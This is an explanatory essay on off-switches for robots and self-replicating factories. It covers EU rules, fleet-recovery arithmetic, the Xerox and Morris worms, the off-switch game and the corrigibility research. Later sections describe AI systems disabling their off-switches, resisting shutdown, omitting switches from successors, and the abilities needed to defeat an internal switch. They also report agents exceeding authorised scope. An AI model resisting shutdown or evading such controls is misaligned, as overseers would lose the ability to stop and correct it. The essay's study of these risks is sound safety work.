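The emergency stop on an industrial machine is usually a large red button on a yellow background. Pressing it breaks a circuit that has to stay closed for the machine to run, so a cut wire also stops the machine. The button stays down until someone releases it, and the machine then needs a separate command to start again.

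Engineers use two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the motors have brought the machine to rest, then cuts it. Either kind usually works for a robot arm bolted to the floor, because spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints when the current stops.

A walking robot stays upright by constantly making small corrections, so it falls if it loses power in mid-stride. An off-switch meant to protect a worker could therefore make the robot fall on him. An 80-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres releases about 630 joules, as much as a 16-kilogram weight dropped from four metres.

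A controlled stop gives the robot time to put down its load and kneel before the power goes off. But kneeling requires working sensors, motors and software, and a fault in one of them may be why somebody pressed the button. Designers can add a separate timer that cuts the power after, say, three seconds, whether or not the robot has knelt. People would still need to stay clear in case it fell.

Stopping a whole building site or factory safely takes longer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask in *Corrigibility*, a paper on AI systems that accept correction, what a system should do if it receives a stop signal while constructing a building. Halting the heavy machinery immediately could endanger people nearby. If the system had to take down what it had built, parts of the system would need to keep running for hours or days.

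### European law and humanoid standards

The European Union requires an emergency stop on most machinery, with exceptions such as machines that a stop button would not make safer. Its Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, requires the stop to end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks. Where relevant, a supervisor must also be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely or send them to a safe position. These rules cover machines that a company builds for its own use, so a company couldn't avoid them by keeping all the robots its self-replicating factory built.

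Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt. This requirement was due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Whether Article 14 applies to a particular factory robot depends on whether the Act classes its AI as high-risk.

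Neither law specifies what share of a fleet a stop command must reach.

Technical standards specify the engineering details, but those for humanoids are unfinished. The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was updated in 2025 but mostly covers arms that don't need power to stay upright. That year, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also took up ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. ISO standards usually take about three years, so this one may not be finished before 2028. Meanwhile, factories can keep people away from walking robots or use robots with stable wheeled bases.

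### When some of the machines keep running

A stop command sent to a large fleet will probably fail to stop some machines. A few will be out of range, and others will have broken receivers or software that ignores the command. People could deal with the remaining machines one at a time in an ordinary fleet, but self-replicating machines can build replacements for the ones that stopped.

If the command stops a share *s* of the machines, and the rest double every *T*, the fleet returns to its old size after

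recovery time = *T* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)).

| Share stopped | Doubling in 1 year | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 4 months | 1 week |
| 90% | 3.3 years | 13 months | 3.3 weeks |
| 99% | 6.6 years | 27 months | 6.6 weeks |
| 99.9% | 10 years | 40 months | 10 weeks |
| 99.9999% | 20 years | 80 months | 20 weeks |

Stopping 99.9 per cent of the machines sets the fleet back by about ten doublings. If the fleet doubles every year, people have a decade to find the machines still running, which is probably long enough, but they have only ten weeks if it doubles every week. A one-week doubling time is much shorter than the estimates for automated industry, though it might be possible for very small machines.

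The formula applies only if the survivors can still copy themselves. A thousand robots scattered across a continent may have no working steelworks or chip plant among them, in which case they would recover much more slowly or not at all.

Recovery could also be much faster than the formula predicts, because the stopped machines still exist. Suppose a command stops all but 1,000 of a million robots, and each working robot can restart one other every hour. If the restarted robots do the same, all million will be running again in about ten hours. To prevent this, restarting should require something the robots don't have, such as a code held by a person, or people should quickly remove the stopped robots' batteries.

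Repeating the command helps if the survivors missed it by chance. If 1,000 robots were out of range and the second command also reaches 99.9 per cent of them, only about one will still be running. But if all 1,000 have faulty receivers, repeating the command will stop none of them. If they also build the same fault into their copies, after ten doublings there will be about a million robots that nobody can stop by radio.

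### Robots, power, parts or instructions

People could also cut off something the machines need:

| What people cut off | Running machines | Copying | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots themselves, by command | Stop within seconds | Stops | Some robots don't receive or obey the command |
| Electricity | Stop when their batteries run down | Stops soon after | The factory may have its own solar panels |
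| Imported parts | Continue until they wear out | Stops when stocks run out | Stockpiles and substitutes |
| Outside instructions | Stop or finish their current task | Stops when no new instructions arrive | Stored copies of the instructions |

Cutting the electricity may be the best way to shut down large factories. Freitas and Gilbreath described a signal from Earth, sent on a special channel, that could cut the main power supply of one lunar factory, a group or all of them. They expected this to make factories easier to control than living things, which generate energy separately in every cell. On Earth, however, shutting down a regional grid would also cut power to hospitals and homes.

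Freitas and Gilbreath were less confident about replicators weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes. Once there were many of these, they might be almost physically impossible to control. One proposed remedy was to build predator machines that dismantle the surplus. Freitas and Gilbreath argued that a steady supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population, provided dismantling was much faster than copying.

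The longer the delay, the more predators are needed. A population of a million machines that doubles every year initially grows at a rate of about 690,000 a year. If each predator can dismantle ten machines a day, about 190 predators could hold the population steady. After ten more years of unchecked growth, nearly 200,000 would be needed. The predators would also need a reliable off-switch of their own.

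These methods could be combined. If a stop command quickly halted most of the machines but not all, cutting off imported parts would then keep the rest from building replacements.

### The Xerox worm

Programmers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto had to stop a runaway population of programs around 1980. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes the software, which spread across idle computers on a network of more than 100 machines. Shoch and Hupp called each running program a worm and each computer it used a segment. A worm had a target number of segments, which regularly exchanged status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as failed, found another idle computer and copied the program there.

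One night, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running as a test. In the morning they found dozens of computers crashed. When they restarted one, the worm soon took it over and crashed it again. They suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted and could no longer start properly. The worm would then have kept looking for new computers because it could never complete its set of working segments. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, so nobody could switch them off by hand.

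Shoch and Hupp had built in an emergency stop. A separate control program sent a message over the network that stopped every worm, whatever it was doing. By then, about 100 computers around the building had crashed and needed restarting.

The worm's target number of segments didn't prevent this failure because its count of them was wrong. A broken network connection could also cause growth. If it separated the segments of a two-segment worm, each would register the other as lost and replace it. When the connection returned, there would be two complete worms.

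The team later wrote a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down a worm that grew too large. They also made segments shut themselves down if they kept having trouble receiving reports. After the test period, the worms ran without problems until people stopped them, and one ran for more than a month.

### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. It was supposed to avoid filling computers with copies of itself. Before copying itself to a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there, and if so, it normally moved on.

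Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer. He badly underestimated how often the worm would query each computer. A few queries would have mattered little, but after 70 yes answers a computer could have ten extra copies. He also expected copies to disappear when people shut down their computers, typically every week or two, but the copies accumulated much faster than that.

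The Morris worm had no emergency stop. Morris and a friend sent a message explaining how to kill it, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late. Computer staff, mostly at universities, removed the worm from most machines within two or three days and closed the security holes it had used.

#### What carries over to robots

Physical machines copy themselves much more slowly than computer worms, so people would have more time to respond. But people would also have more work to do afterwards, because a stopped robot may be blocking a road or holding a heavy load, whereas they can restart a crashed computer where it stands.

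Xerox's emergency stop worked because the runaway copies could still receive and act on the message. Shoch and Hupp's team also controlled the software and had access to the whole network. A fleet with many owners might have no single command that stops every machine. The stop command should also have its own channel, separate from the robots' ordinary work traffic, so that a runaway fleet can't clog it the way the Morris worm clogged the internet.

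Robot makers could easily repeat Morris's mistake. A company would worry about a competitor or hacker sending false commands, and might program its robots to ignore some stop commands. Digital signatures would be safer, because they let a robot check that a command came from someone with the right key. Several people or organisations should hold keys, in case the company that built the fleet goes bankrupt or refuses to stop it.

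### The off-switch game

An AI system may anticipate that people will stop it, unlike Morris's worm, which had no understanding of the people trying to remove it. If the system's score depends on production, it has a reason to disable its off-switch, because being switched off would lower the score. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a robot would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

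In the model, a robot considering an action can take it without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or press the off-switch. The robot aims to benefit the person but doesn't know for certain whether the action would do so. Switching off has a value of zero.

Suppose the action is building another factory. The robot estimates a 70 per cent chance that the factory is worth 10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because it takes land she needs. If the robot builds without asking, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the good factory and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch working.

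With a person who never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the robot's other choices. If *U* is the value of the action to the person,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of letting her decide once she knows what the action is worth to her. The right side is the best the robot can do by deciding for her.

People do make mistakes, however, and a confident robot has less reason to tolerate them. The last column below shows how often the person can make the wrong choice before the robot does better by acting without her:

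| Robot's confidence that the factory is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if she never errs | Error rate at which acting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any errors at all |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off, because the car has much better information about how to drive safely. But a factory's AI system might also stop its adult supervisors from switching it off if it became confident enough in its own judgement.

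#### Objections to the game

The model assumes that the robot wants to benefit the person and only needs to learn how. Designers don't know how to guarantee that. Soares and colleagues had already objected that a system can be uncertain about details while being wrong about the goal. They imagine a system that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might try to learn which drugs satisfy people most, but it would still resist if people tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging them. Similarly, a factory's AI system might be unsure which robots people like best but take for granted that people always want more.

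The model also has no penalty for waiting. If each wait reduced its payoff by 0.5, the robot with 99 per cent confidence would get 9.4 by waiting and 9.7 by acting. A factory that makes thousands of decisions a day could lose a lot of production by asking about each one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Designers can't solve this just by making robots extremely uncertain, because such robots would be less useful, especially when they had many actions to choose from. Companies would then have a reason to sell more confident robots.

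*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises some of the original paper's mathematical assumptions as typically unrealistic, including a bell-shaped distribution for the robot's beliefs and a particular pattern of human error in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. It extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, which makes the result more general but doesn't show how to build a robot with the right goal.

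### When machines build their successors

A factory's AI system could accept its own shutdown and still build machines that don't accept theirs. Soares and colleagues therefore require a system to create new systems only if those also obey shutdown commands. They also require that it shut down when told, neither prevent nor cause the shutdown command, and otherwise do its normal job.

They tested a proposed solution called utility indifference. If somebody presses the button, the system receives compensation that brings its expected score up to what it would have been if nobody had:

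compensation = expected normal score without a shutdown − expected shutdown score.

The system then gains nothing by keeping people away from the button, but it also has no reason to give its successors an off-switch. Suppose it is writing software for a fleet of excavators that would complete 999 units of work with an off-switch and 1,000 without one. If it leaves out the off-switch, the system's expected score is 1,000 whether or not anyone presses the button. Even a penalty of a million for excavators that fail to stop makes no difference, because the compensation rises by the same amount.

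Another flaw in the method is that the system plans as if nobody will press the button. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. It builds an arm that presses the system's shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the system calculates an expected score of 10 instead of 5, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

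Designers could penalise a system for building machines without off-switches. Soares and colleagues reject this because the system would still have a reason to look for ways around the rule, such as fitting switches that nobody can reach. A system ordered to preserve the ability to shut down above all else might use enormous resources checking and rechecking that the switches worked.

Small failures add up over many generations. Suppose 1 in 100 copies made by robots with working off-switches lacks one, and robots without one never build it into their copies. After 20 doublings, a shutdown command would stop only about 90 per cent of the fleet, and the remaining robots could restore it to its former size in 3.4 doublings. Inspectors could prevent this by testing the switch on every new robot, but in a fully automated factory the inspectors would also be machines. No general test can determine,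 for every possible program, whether it will always obey a shutdown command, though a program can be checked over a limited number of steps.

#### Does this apply to real systems?

Soares and colleagues assume a system that maximises an expected score, which may be a poor description of today's language models. They present the shutdown button as a simplified problem for study, not a practical design. They found no solution that met all their requirements. Their examples don't show how often real systems would resist shutdown.

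Engineers can also put off-switches outside an AI system's control, for example in a separate power circuit. This is worth doing whatever the system's goals are, but the system might learn to get around the switches. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope that year.

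NASA's 1980 team listed at least four abilities a machine would need to find and disable an off-switch inside itself (Freitas and Gilbreath): forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own parts. A machine that lacked any of these probably couldn't do it, though the team didn't know whether all four would be enough. A self-replicating factory would need most of them to repair itself and adapt to new conditions, so it would be hard to keep them out of the factory as a whole. People should therefore keep at least one off-switch where the factory's machines can't reach it.

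### The cost of stopping

People may hesitate to use an off-switch even if it works, because they need what the machines do. Suppose robots deliver all the food to a city whose shops hold three days' supply. If the robots stop for a week, the shops will be empty for four days unless people can take over the deliveries. Few people may still know how, and the city may have scrapped its old lorries.

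Freitas and Gilbreath discussed off-switches as part of what they called the "unpluggability problem". They thought that abandoning a technology after it had changed society was difficult or impossible, and often unwise, though many people reassure themselves that they can always pull the plug on a machine. They asked whether Americans in 1980 could have unplugged all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions. They estimated that reversing the industrial revolution would kill hundreds of millions of people.

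They didn't assume that people should keep final control over their machines, and wanted further study of whether this was advisable or even necessary. But they considered it imperative to look for ways to keep the machines beneficial before the machines were widely used.

Delay makes it harder to decide whether to stop a fleet of machines. People can stop a small fleet easily, but they may have little evidence that anything is wrong. By the time they have that evidence, more people may depend on the machines.

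Separate off-switches would make a shutdown less disruptive. People could halt the machines that build new factories while leaving water pumps and delivery robots running. General-purpose robots could move from delivering goods to building factories, so the switches should also cover equipment that is hard to replace, such as furnaces and chip plants. A city could also run regular drills, switching off a tenth of its delivery robots for a day each month to find out whether the command reached them all and whether people could still get food to the shops.
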